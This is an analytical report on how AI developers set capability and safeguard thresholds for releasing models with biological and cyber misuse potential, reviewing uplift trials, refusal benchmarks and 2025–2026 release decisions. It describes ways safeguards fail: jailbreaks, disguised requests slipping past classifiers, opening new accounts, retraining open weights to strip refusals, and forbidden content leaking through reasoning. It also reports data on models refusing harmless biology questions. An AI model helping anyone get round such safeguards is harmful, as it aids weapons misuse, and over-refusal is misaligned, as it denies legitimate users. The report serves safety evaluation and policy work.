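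There are two explanations for the small effect. One is that novices lacked manual skill, which a chatbot can't give them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. The other is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, compared participants' chats with their laboratory notebooks for a DNA task step done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a choice of materials and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded at the practical work, a rate of 41%, which is about twice the rate implied by the original count.

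This matters for release thresholds because a model's bad advice is easier to correct than a novice's lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models gave novices little help with the whole sequence, but it cannot show the same for models released since.

### Novices at a computer

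*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models of the same generation. Its 57 novices answered questions and solved problems from eight biology tests, taking up to 13 hours on the longest. With AI, their accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure, that novices were "4.16×" more accurate, is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure.

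On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts without AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. This comparison may favor the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Participants alternated between working with and without AI, and ten people without a scientific background did most of the question sets, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to other novices.

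On most tests, the best model alone scored higher than the novices who used it. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% alone, and novices with AI scored 25.3%. A release threshold based only on the model's own score would therefore rely on an overestimate of how well these novices could do with its help. But the gap could close quickly as people learn when to trust the models.

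AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, on which novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key research paper, and they suspect that a model could have helped mainly by finding that paper. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is less reliable than the others. If their explanation is right, the uplift on such tasks depends heavily on the quality of the control group's sources.

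### Why the trials disagree

The biological trials measure different parts of what an attacker would have to do.

| Trial | Participants | Work | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams | Planning an attack | – | No significant difference |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 people in the biological groups | Planning an attack | – | No material uplift |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people | Eight weeks at a laboratory bench | 6.6% succeeded | 5.2% succeeded |
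| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people | Questions and computer tasks | About 5% accuracy | Over 17% accuracy |

On a computer task, the model can do nearly all the work, and a novice only needs to pass on its answer. A plan is also text, but it has to be right at every stage, and experts grade it on whether it would work in practice. In the lab, the novice has to understand the advice, notice when it is wrong and carry it out by hand, and a mistake in one task can block the next. The same model would plausibly produce a large uplift on computer tasks and almost none in the lab.

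Planning trials have also had different results. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, participants with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it, while Amazon found no material uplift in biology. The two trials used different models, grading and criteria, so their results don't contradict each other.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested both planning and laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* summarises the results, which appeared in December 2025. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, and the institute checked feasibility in a laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That doesn't by itself show uplift, because novices may succeed without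 AI too. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at growing cells.

A trial being prepared at the University of Virginia should help show whether novices using AI fail at lab work because the advice is bad or because they lack hands-on skill. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, the researchers plan to have about 150 biology students write or correct laboratory protocols with either a leading AI model or a web search. Laboratory staff will then try to carry out each protocol on harmless organisms, without knowing which group wrote it. If the protocols written with AI work but novices still fail in the lab, a lack of hands-on skill would be the more likely cause.

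A release rule can use trials of computer tasks as rule-out tests. In laboratory trials, high uplift would be alarming, but low uplift is reassuring only if enough of the control group succeeds for the trial to detect a difference.

### Cyber attacks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for the AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. All 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish, and half of them had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

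AI mostly made no significant difference to how many people completed the attacks. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. AI helped novices mostly at the beginning, by giving them basic skills or the motivation to continue. Half of those with AI ran into refusals, so the results apply better to public access than to a helpful-only model.

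A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which the model runs commands itself, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). With simple prompts that required no real knowledge of security, it solved every challenge, including the harder attacks, in under an hour, compared with the eight hours given to the human participants. The total cost was less than $20.

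This was a test by researchers, not a second trial with novices, but it shows fairly clearly that a release threshold based on the human trial would have cleared a capability that was about to become widely available. The trial measured how well a person could attack a system with a chatbot's advice, and the person's skill mattered much less once the model could carry out the attack alone. Both studies are limited because their simulated targets had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders to future tests, although this makes the tests more complex and expensive.

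### Can a trial finish before the release?

Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped to lead the trial. LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions, cost more, at an estimated $2.9 million, but a developer can rerun a question set on each new model for very little, whereas each new trial needs new volunteers. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants.

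Time is the hardest problem in using these trials for release decisions. According to METR, companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned launch. The laboratory work alone in Active Site's trial took eight weeks, and four new leading models came out in the meantime. Active Site let participants use some of these models as they appeared, which made the trial more realistic, but its result can't be attributed to any single model. It published the result in February 2026, six months after the last session.

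Planning trials are quicker to run. Each of Amazon's participants finished in one or two days, so a developer that had already recruited and vetted volunteers and graders might complete such a trial in a few weeks. It would need new volunteers for the next model, because the first group would have learned from planning an attack.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any launch. Developers would keep using question sets to test each new model, and would use the trials to learn what the scores mean in practice. METR says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are there. But a release rule for one company's model requires a group that uses only that model. With 75 people per group, a shared trial of four companies' models and one control group would need 375 participants.

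Even regular trials leave long gaps. If a trial starts every six months and takes three months to run and analyse, a model that just misses the start has to wait nine months for a result, and its developer may well have replaced it by then. The release rule therefore has to state what happens in the meantime. It could require full protections until a trial has cleared the model, or apply the last trial's result to any model that scores no higher than the tested ones on a fixed set of questions. METR would tolerate a release before the trial result only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards afterwards and the risk in the interval is low. The first condition rules out releasing a model's weights before its trial is finished.

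## What can be released once a threshold is crossed?

Under most safety frameworks, a developer can still release a model that has crossed a capability threshold if its safeguards are good enough. The decision then depends on a second test, of the safeguards rather than the model's abilities. Meta, for example, reassesses the risk of a model rated High once its safeguards are in place, usually by going through the threat scenarios again.

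A release rule needs a safeguard threshold as well as a capability threshold, and the developer has to set both before testing. Safeguard thresholds are hard to write. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. There is also no agreement on how much stronger safeguards should become as models improve.

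### Layers of protection

Developers usually combine several safeguards, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the others.

| Layer | What it does | How it can fail | After release of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Keeps hazardous material out of what the model learns | The model works out the missing knowledge, or looks it up | Remains, but users can train the model on the missing material |
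| Trained refusals | The model declines dangerous requests | A jailbreak, meaning a way of asking that gets around safeguards | Users can train them away |
| Classifiers | Separate programs check requests and answers and block dangerous ones | The user disguises the request | Users can run the model without them |
| Monitoring | Staff and software look for misuse and close accounts | The developer notices too late | Nobody monitors private copies |
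| Identity checks | Limit access to people or organisations the developer has vetted | Users share or steal logins | Anyone can download the model |

*Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, also sorts safeguards by function. It doesn't recommend a particular combination because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new kinds of attack.

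The stronger protections that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 combined most of these layers. Classifiers checked requests and answers in real time. A bug bounty paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, and Anthropic planned to retrain the classifiers on artificial variations of each one they found. Anthropic wanted only to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions and let someone extract a long chain of instructions. It did not try to stop a user from getting a single, commonly available fact.

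### What number would be enough?

A developer can set a safeguard threshold by starting from the acceptable level of harm. If unprotected public access would add $500 million of harm a year and the limit is $5 million, the safeguards can let through at most 1% of that harm. But blocking 99% of dangerous requests may not be enough, because an attacker whose request is blocked can try again.

Suppose that each dangerous request has a chance *q* of getting through, and that each blocked request has a chance *c* of making the developer close the account. The attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens. The chance of getting an answer before losing the account is:

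P = q / (q + (1 − q) × c)

Without monitoring, *c* is zero and P is 100%, so a patient attacker eventually succeeds. The table shows the results when *c* is 10%. The last column gives P²⁰, the probability of success if the attacker needs 20 answers from the same account.

| Chance that a request gets through | Chance of getting one answer | Chance of getting 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | Under 0.01% |
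| 10% | 53% | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 99% | 80% |

These figures support Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks. Safeguards that let through 10% of requests are poor at protecting a single fact but very good at preventing a long chain of instructions. A jailbreak that works 90% of the time defeats them in both cases. A safeguard threshold should limit the share of requests that get through under the best jailbreak skilled testers can find, not only under ordinary requests.

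The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a developer may also detect requests that got through, which would lower the attacker's chances, or that the attacker might open new accounts. With ten accounts, the chance of getting one answer in the first row rises from 9% to 62%. Identity checks help because they make each new account harder to get.

The test also has to be large enough. As with capability tests, about 300 independent attempts must all fail to rule out a 1% success rate. Three hundred rewordings of the same trick wouldn't count as independent, since a classifier that catches one will probably catch most of the others.

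Multiplying the leak rates of separate layers gives the combined rate only if the layers fail independently. If the classifiers and the model's own refusals each miss 5% of dangerous requests, independent failures would let only 0.25% through. But a disguise that gets past the classifiers may also get past the model's refusals, in which case the combined rate could be as high as 5%. Testers need to measure the layers together to learn what the public can get, and separately to learn how much protection would remain if one of them failed.

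### The test of GPT-6.2 Astra

An outside test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026 showed why the separate measurement is needed. SecureBio received access on 26 October, tested several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards switched on, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

One set of tasks involved evading the checks that suppliers of synthetic DNA run on their orders.

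| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Early variant, outer classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Corrected variant, outer classifiers off | 100% |
| Three variants with production safeguards | 100% |

With the outer classifiers off, the model's trained refusals were the only remaining safeguard, and in the early variant they barely worked on this task. The equivalent version of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request. The early variant sometimes replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and helped with the rest, but a user might have been able to apply the same advice to the dangerous version. The model was also good at the task. The variant without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

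SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. OpenAI had corrected the fault, and the new variant refused every request.

A release rule based only on the finished product would have passed the early variant, because the outer classifiers blocked everything. The model's weakness would have mattered only if someone got past them. If the classifiers had missed 5% of requests and the model had refused 2.1% of those, 4.9% of all requests would have got through. SecureBio points out that developers may also switch classifiers off for trusted customers. Those customers would have been using a model with almost no protection against such requests.

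A better rule would require the model's refusals to pass on the most dangerous requests without help from other safeguards. It would also have to leave time for repairs. SecureBio found this fault within four days of getting access, but if the fault had first appeared in its final report, OpenAI would have had four days to fix and retest the model or postpone the launch. Testers also need the right variants of a model, and SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training.

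### Refusing too little and too much

A model that refused every question about biology would meet any limit on dangerous answers, but it would be useless to doctors, students and researchers. A safeguard threshold therefore also needs a minimum rate of answering legitimate requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by SecureBio that measures how models respond to both dangerous and legitimate requests. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers.

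| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the highest-risk topics | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky topics | Everyone |

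For ordinary users, a model should refuse the 398 prompts in the upper two tiers and answer the rest. Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to a model ten times. A block by the developer's filter counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three AI models vote on whether the response contains what the user asked for. A useful answer still counts as an answer if it includes a warning, but general remarks on a related subject count as a refusal.

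Among 52 models from ten developers, the share of hazardous prompts refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The harmless questions it refused were mostly close to the boundary with hazardous ones, not general biology questions.

A single cut-off for hazardous prompts could be misleading. A model that refused all 249 prompts in the highest tier and none of the 149 in the middle tier would score 62.6%. A model that refused every middle-tier prompt but only 100 in the highest tier would get the same score, despite answering 149 of the most dangerous questions. A developer should set a separate cut-off for each tier. The cut-offs should also depend on the release condition, because a model should refuse middle-tier prompts from the public but answer them for a verified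 virologist.

Even within a tier, a model with a good average score can do badly on one theme. A single theme accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts that the four best models answered when they should have refused. These models answered up to 83% of the prompts on that theme, and most of the 52 models answered all of them. An attacker interested in that theme would gain a great deal from a model with an excellent overall score, so the rule should require a minimum score on every theme.

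BioTIER also can't measure how useful a dangerous answer is, because a confident mistake counts the same as a correct instruction. It uses single questions in English, without jailbreaks. A safe public release requires a high score, but because of these limits, the developer also needs evidence from people trying hard to break the safeguards.

### A pass on release day can go out of date

Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models again on 2 July 2026, only weeks after the first run, with the same prompts and grading.

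| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, first run | Hazardous prompts refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

If the safeguard threshold had been 70%, Grok 4.20 would have passed in May and failed in July, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have done the reverse. The answers to harmless prompts hardly changed. In Gemini's case, Google's service had begun to block requests before the model could answer, though users still saw the same model name. These blocks accounted for none of Gemini's refusals in the first run and almost all of them in the second.

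SecureBio has since begun to run the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of hazardous prompts in early October and about 80% a month later. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of hazardous ones. Anthropic had been reducing false alarms in its classifiers, and this result suggests it did so without weakening the protection. Without repeated tests, nobody outside the company could tell this improvement from Grok's decline.

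Testing safeguards once, before release, shows a developer only how they work at that time. A capability score can also go out of date as users find better prompts and tools, but a developer can change safeguards overnight with a new filter setting. The release rule should treat safeguards as part of the product and require a new test before any change to them reaches users. It should also require an outside group to repeat the test on a schedule, in case the developer overlooks a change or doesn't report it.

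The rule also has to state what happens when a released model's score falls below a set floor. If the floor were 85%, Grok 4.7 would have fallen below it within about a month. The developer could then restore the previous filter settings within a fixed number of days or restrict access until it had done so. It should set the floor some way below the score required for release, so that small random changes in the score don't trigger these measures.

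### Release to vetted users first

When safeguards aren't good enough for a public release, a developer can still release the model to a limited group. OpenAI did this in April 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), only qualified business customers in the United States could use it at first. In September, OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide.

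To use OpenAI's most capable biological model, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. Organisations that need only OpenAI's general models for biology can apply through a separate scheme, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which requires details about the applicant and their planned uses. OpenAI therefore has at least three levels of access to biological help: public access, vetted access to its general models, and vetted access to its most capable biological model.

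Vetting reduces the number of possible attackers, but the model remains just as dangerous when used by anyone who gets through. If OpenAI approved 500 organisations and each gave access to 100 employees, 50,000 people could use the model, although OpenAI would have examined only 500 applications. Marshall and colleagues list shared logins and false identities among the obstacles to vetting, and add that a developer can check a person's identity much more easily than their intentions. The model should therefore still refuse vetted users' requests in the highest tier, which hardly any legitimate project needs.

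In computer security, early access for selected users also gives defenders a head start. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave some companies and government agencies access to Mythos Preview, which they used to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls this an ad hoc success, because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. When Anthropic released Fable to the public two months later, officials feared that users could get around its safeguards and had to improvise a response.

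A rule written in advance could have made the move from vetted to public access less improvised by setting how long the restricted period lasts, which repairs defenders must finish, and which safeguard test the model must pass before access widens. The restricted period would probably have to differ in length between fields. A company can often repair a software flaw in days or weeks, but a new vaccine or a stockpile of protective equipment takes much longer, so a two-month delay helps less against a biological threat. OpenAI has also tried to help biological defenders by sponsoring access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*).

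### Why open weights need a different test

Releasing a model's weights removes nearly all the layers of safeguards described above, and the developer can't undo the release. Because few safeguards remain to assess, the decision depends again on capability, specifically what a skilled attacker could get the model to do by training it further.

A developer may also publish the weights of a model it first offered through its own service. Meta's framework treats this change as a reason to update the model's risk report promptly. This is sensible because the original release decision may have depended on safeguards that publishing the weights removes.

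Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested for the worst case by training the model for misuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, which assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise and at least $1 million to spend on computation, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

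OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This reduced its refusals to nearly zero and did little damage to its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking contests, and kept both versions private.

Wallace and colleagues compared the scores with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level in both fields, so an altered gpt-oss that couldn't outperform o3 was probably below High too. In biology, they also compared the altered gpt-oss with three of the strongest open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

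| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge in biology | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Long written questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting laboratory work | Lower | Significantly higher |
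| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About the same | 3–5 points above DeepSeek with a browser |
| Professional hacking contests | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The unaltered model scored zero on the long questions about biological threats because it refused them all. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline.

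The extra training helped much less in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional contest problems. That many attempts might be practical against a private copy of software but would be risky against a live system.

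OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biological data. gpt-oss still scored about the same in biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved that data. If these changes had worked well, gpt-oss should have scored lower. The result is disappointing because data filtering is the only safeguard that remains after open release, although a more thorough filter might have had a larger effect.

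### The decision rule for gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two questions behind the release decision: whether attackers could train the model to reach the High level in biology, chemistry or cyber security, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that a version trained in this way did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

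Both answers favoured release, so OpenAI did not have to decide which question mattered more, but a future developer might have to. Suppose an altered model reaches High but is no better than an open model that people can already download. The developer may release it if a "no" to either question is enough, but must withhold it if both answers have to be "no". A written rule should specify in advance whether one "no" is enough.

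Wallace and colleagues want developers of open models to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase over existing models, because small increases can add up over successive releases (the ratcheting effect). If a rule allowed each release to score up to 3 points above the best open model, ten releases could raise the best score by 30 points. A developer can prevent this by comparing every model with the same fixed reference, such as the best open model on a stated date, and by setting an absolute limit that applies regardless of the comparison.

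The comparison also has to treat all the models alike. OpenAI trained gpt-oss for misuse but left the other open models as they were, so the test probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead and erred on the side of caution. A less careful developer could understate its own model's lead by comparing it, unaltered, with altered versions of its competitors.

"Already available" should mean that people can already get help of the same quality, which refusal tests can't establish. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts, and adding five other models raised the total only to 388. A strict refusal policy at one company therefore does little to keep people from getting some kind of answer. But Marshall and colleagues did not check whether DeepSeek's answers were correct, and a stronger model might give a workable answer where a weaker model's answer is plausible but wrong.

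The gpt-oss study also measured the worst case only with the methods and budget of 2025. Wallace and colleagues admit that they used fairly simple tools and small training sets, and that better ones might have made the model more capable. This is another reason for a wide safety margin with open weights.

### Open models in 2026

Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. By late 2026, large open models had overtaken some closed models that OpenAI treats as High. Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo on 1 December and compared it with 12 other models on coding, science and office work. The table below includes GPT-5.5, a closed model that OpenAI treats as High in both biology and cyber security.

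| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private software engineering tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 55.3 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, tasks at a command line | 46.2 | 63.3 | 13.1 | 58.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 6.3 | 67.9 |

None of these tests measures dangerous capabilities, and a model can write good software without being able to attack a well-defended network. But the two tasks require many of the same skills. If an open model outperforms GPT-5.5 on all three tests, its developer should assume the model might also reach High, and should run the dangerous-capability tests on an altered version before publishing the weights.

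Amazon's safety framework requires appropriate safeguards for any model that crosses a critical capability threshold. For a model on Amazon's own servers, these could include classifiers and monitoring. For open weights, they would be almost entirely limited to changes in training, and experience with gpt-oss suggests that such changes may not be enough. If they are not, the developer would have to keep the weights private. Amazon has published a full risk evaluation of an earlier model, Nova 2.0 Lite, covering CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). Such an evaluation could support an open release if it also tested a version of the model trained for misuse.

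Outside researchers have tested whether models from Mistral, a French company, and from several Chinese laboratories refuse hazardous prompts. In the BioTIER study, three Mistral models refused between 9.1% and 10.2% of such prompts. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused 33.4%. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model refused 47.1%, the highest rate among the open models.

These differences matter less for a decision on open weights than they seem to. Someone with the skills to retrain a model can remove its refusals whether it starts at 47% or 9%, so the scores mostly describe what a casual user will get. They also don't measure how much the models could help with a weapon. A laboratory could still have good grounds to release a model that refuses little if it had shown that an altered version lacks the dangerous capability.

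Even the refusal scores may be too favourable. Ubicloud compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. It found that an open model could refuse in its answer but include the forbidden content in its written reasoning, which users can also read. Ubicloud is a cloud computing vendor, not a specialist in safety testing, but the finding is easy to check. BioTIER would miss such cases because it grades the reasoning only when the answer is empty. A safeguard test for open models should grade everything the user can see.

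Comparisons between open models would be more useful if laboratories in different countries ran the same capability tests. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI have set up a working group on biological evaluations, with members from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. If its members agree on common methods, a developer could use them to compare its altered model with Chinese and American open models.

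## Have thresholds decided real releases?

Since 2025, written thresholds have led developers to add protections to several models they could not show to be safe. Thresholds have had much less influence on decisions to hold models back. In five of the ten decisions below, a company or the US government withheld, withdrew, limited or delayed a model although no published threshold for dual-use capabilities required it. None of the ten decisions was based solely on a published test score.

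| Decision | Published threshold behind it | Crossed? | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025: released with stronger protections | Help with weapons for people with basic training | Not ruled out | The policy's default for unclear cases |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025: released with stronger safeguards | OpenAI's High level in biology | Not ruled out | Precaution |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026: released with stronger safeguards | OpenAI's High level in cyber security | Not ruled out | Precaution |
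| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: selected partners only | None | – | Anthropic's judgement |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026: Fable released to the public with extra safeguards | Help with novel weapons | Judged not crossed | Anthropic's judgement |
| The same two models, June 2026: withdrawn for 19 days | None | – | The US government |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026: limited release at first | None | – | A request from the US government |
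| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: cleared for release with stronger protections | OpenAI's Critical level in cyber security | Yes | The threshold, then a judgement about safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026: shelved | None | – | Alignment tests |
| A new Anthropic model, November 2026: delayed by six weeks | None | – | A judgement that safeguards were not ready |

### Stronger protections without proof of danger

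When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons. The result of its small planning trial was just below the limit. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, then in force, allowed release if either the model was sufficiently far from the threshold, or it had crossed the threshold and Anthropic had added stronger protections and checked that the model did not need more.

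Opus 4 didn't clearly fit either description, but the policy had a default for unclear cases. Anthropic explained at the time that it had to use the stronger protections unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. It had not determined this for Opus 4, so on that reading the rule decided the outcome. Anthropic also called the step proactive and pointed out that its policy allowed a higher standard than it was sure it needed. On either account, a doubtful result was a reason for stronger protections under the default, but not under the trial's cut-off.

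Anthropic could follow the default without much difficulty. When it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it warned that this might happen, and by May it had the protections ready, including more than 100 security controls. The case is therefore poor evidence of what the company would have done if the protections had still been months away.

The protections did not cover all users. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026, 11 months after the company introduced the classifiers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report and downgraded the verdict it had given in February. Contractors are less worrying than anonymous members of the public, but a rule that requires protections should specify which users they apply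 to.

Anthropic had said that it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A year later, in June 2026, it wrote of the much stronger Mythos 5 that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and it treated the model as if it did. The company also says that it may examine such questions in less detail once the necessary protections are in place, because the answer then matters less to its assessment of risk. This saves effort, but the public may never learn when a model crossed the threshold.

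OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026, the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cyber security, again without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold.

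In all three cases, the company used a written threshold to decide which protections to prepare. But none of the companies' tests had shown that the model had crossed the threshold, and each company released its model.

### Mythos Preview and the missing cyber threshold

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. In later tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it gave access only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. It had never published a system card for a model without making the model generally available.

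Anthropic wrote that its decision not to release Mythos Preview to everyone "does not stem from" the requirements of its policy. None of the policy's four thresholds covered cyber attacks. Two covered known and novel chemical and biological weapons, one covered AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage, and one covered automated research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from novel weapons would have stayed low even with a general release, so the thresholds did not prevent one.

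Anthropic's policy already lacked a threshold for cyber capabilities in October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that month's version of the policy, quotes Anthropic as writing that cyber operations "require significant investigation". Almost 18 months later, Anthropic still had no such threshold when it had a model that it considered too risky for general release because of its cyber capabilities.

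Mythos Preview would probably have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber attacks, since major operating systems and browsers plausibly count as well-protected critical systems. OpenAI would then have had to halt development until it specified safeguards, so whether a written rule applied to the model depended on which company built it.

Anthropic was more cautious than its policy required. But if a competitor had been about to release a similar model and Anthropic had decided to launch its own, no threshold in the policy would have prevented the launch.

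Anthropic's policy required it to publish an analysis when a model is significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company missed the deadline for publishing this analysis. The dispute is partly about when Anthropic first deployed the model, which is harder to determine when selected partners get access before the public.

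Anthropic also warned that its tests were becoming less useful for such decisions. Mythos Preview did so well on many of the most objective tests that the company had to rely on noisy performance trends and subjective staff opinions. Late in testing, Anthropic also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. There was no cyber threshold, but these problems would have affected one too.

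### A new definition two weeks before Mythos 5

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

| | Until 26 May 2026 | From 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significantly helps to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Replaces the scarce expertise of a world-leading specialist, from design to deployment |
| People it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
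| Possible harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |

Anthropic gave two accounts of the change. In the policy's changelog, it said it had revised the threshold to match the threat more closely. Two days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It added that its earlier arguments that past models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

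Critics rejected the second account. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, called the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and the change a weakening of the policy. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also argues that the revision made the threshold harder to meet. They are right that a model must now give more help. A model that made an expert team much faster could have met the old definition, but it meets the new one only if it can replace a specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. But the new threshold is not strictly harder, because it also covers less destructive weapons. A model that replaced a specialist in making a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one.

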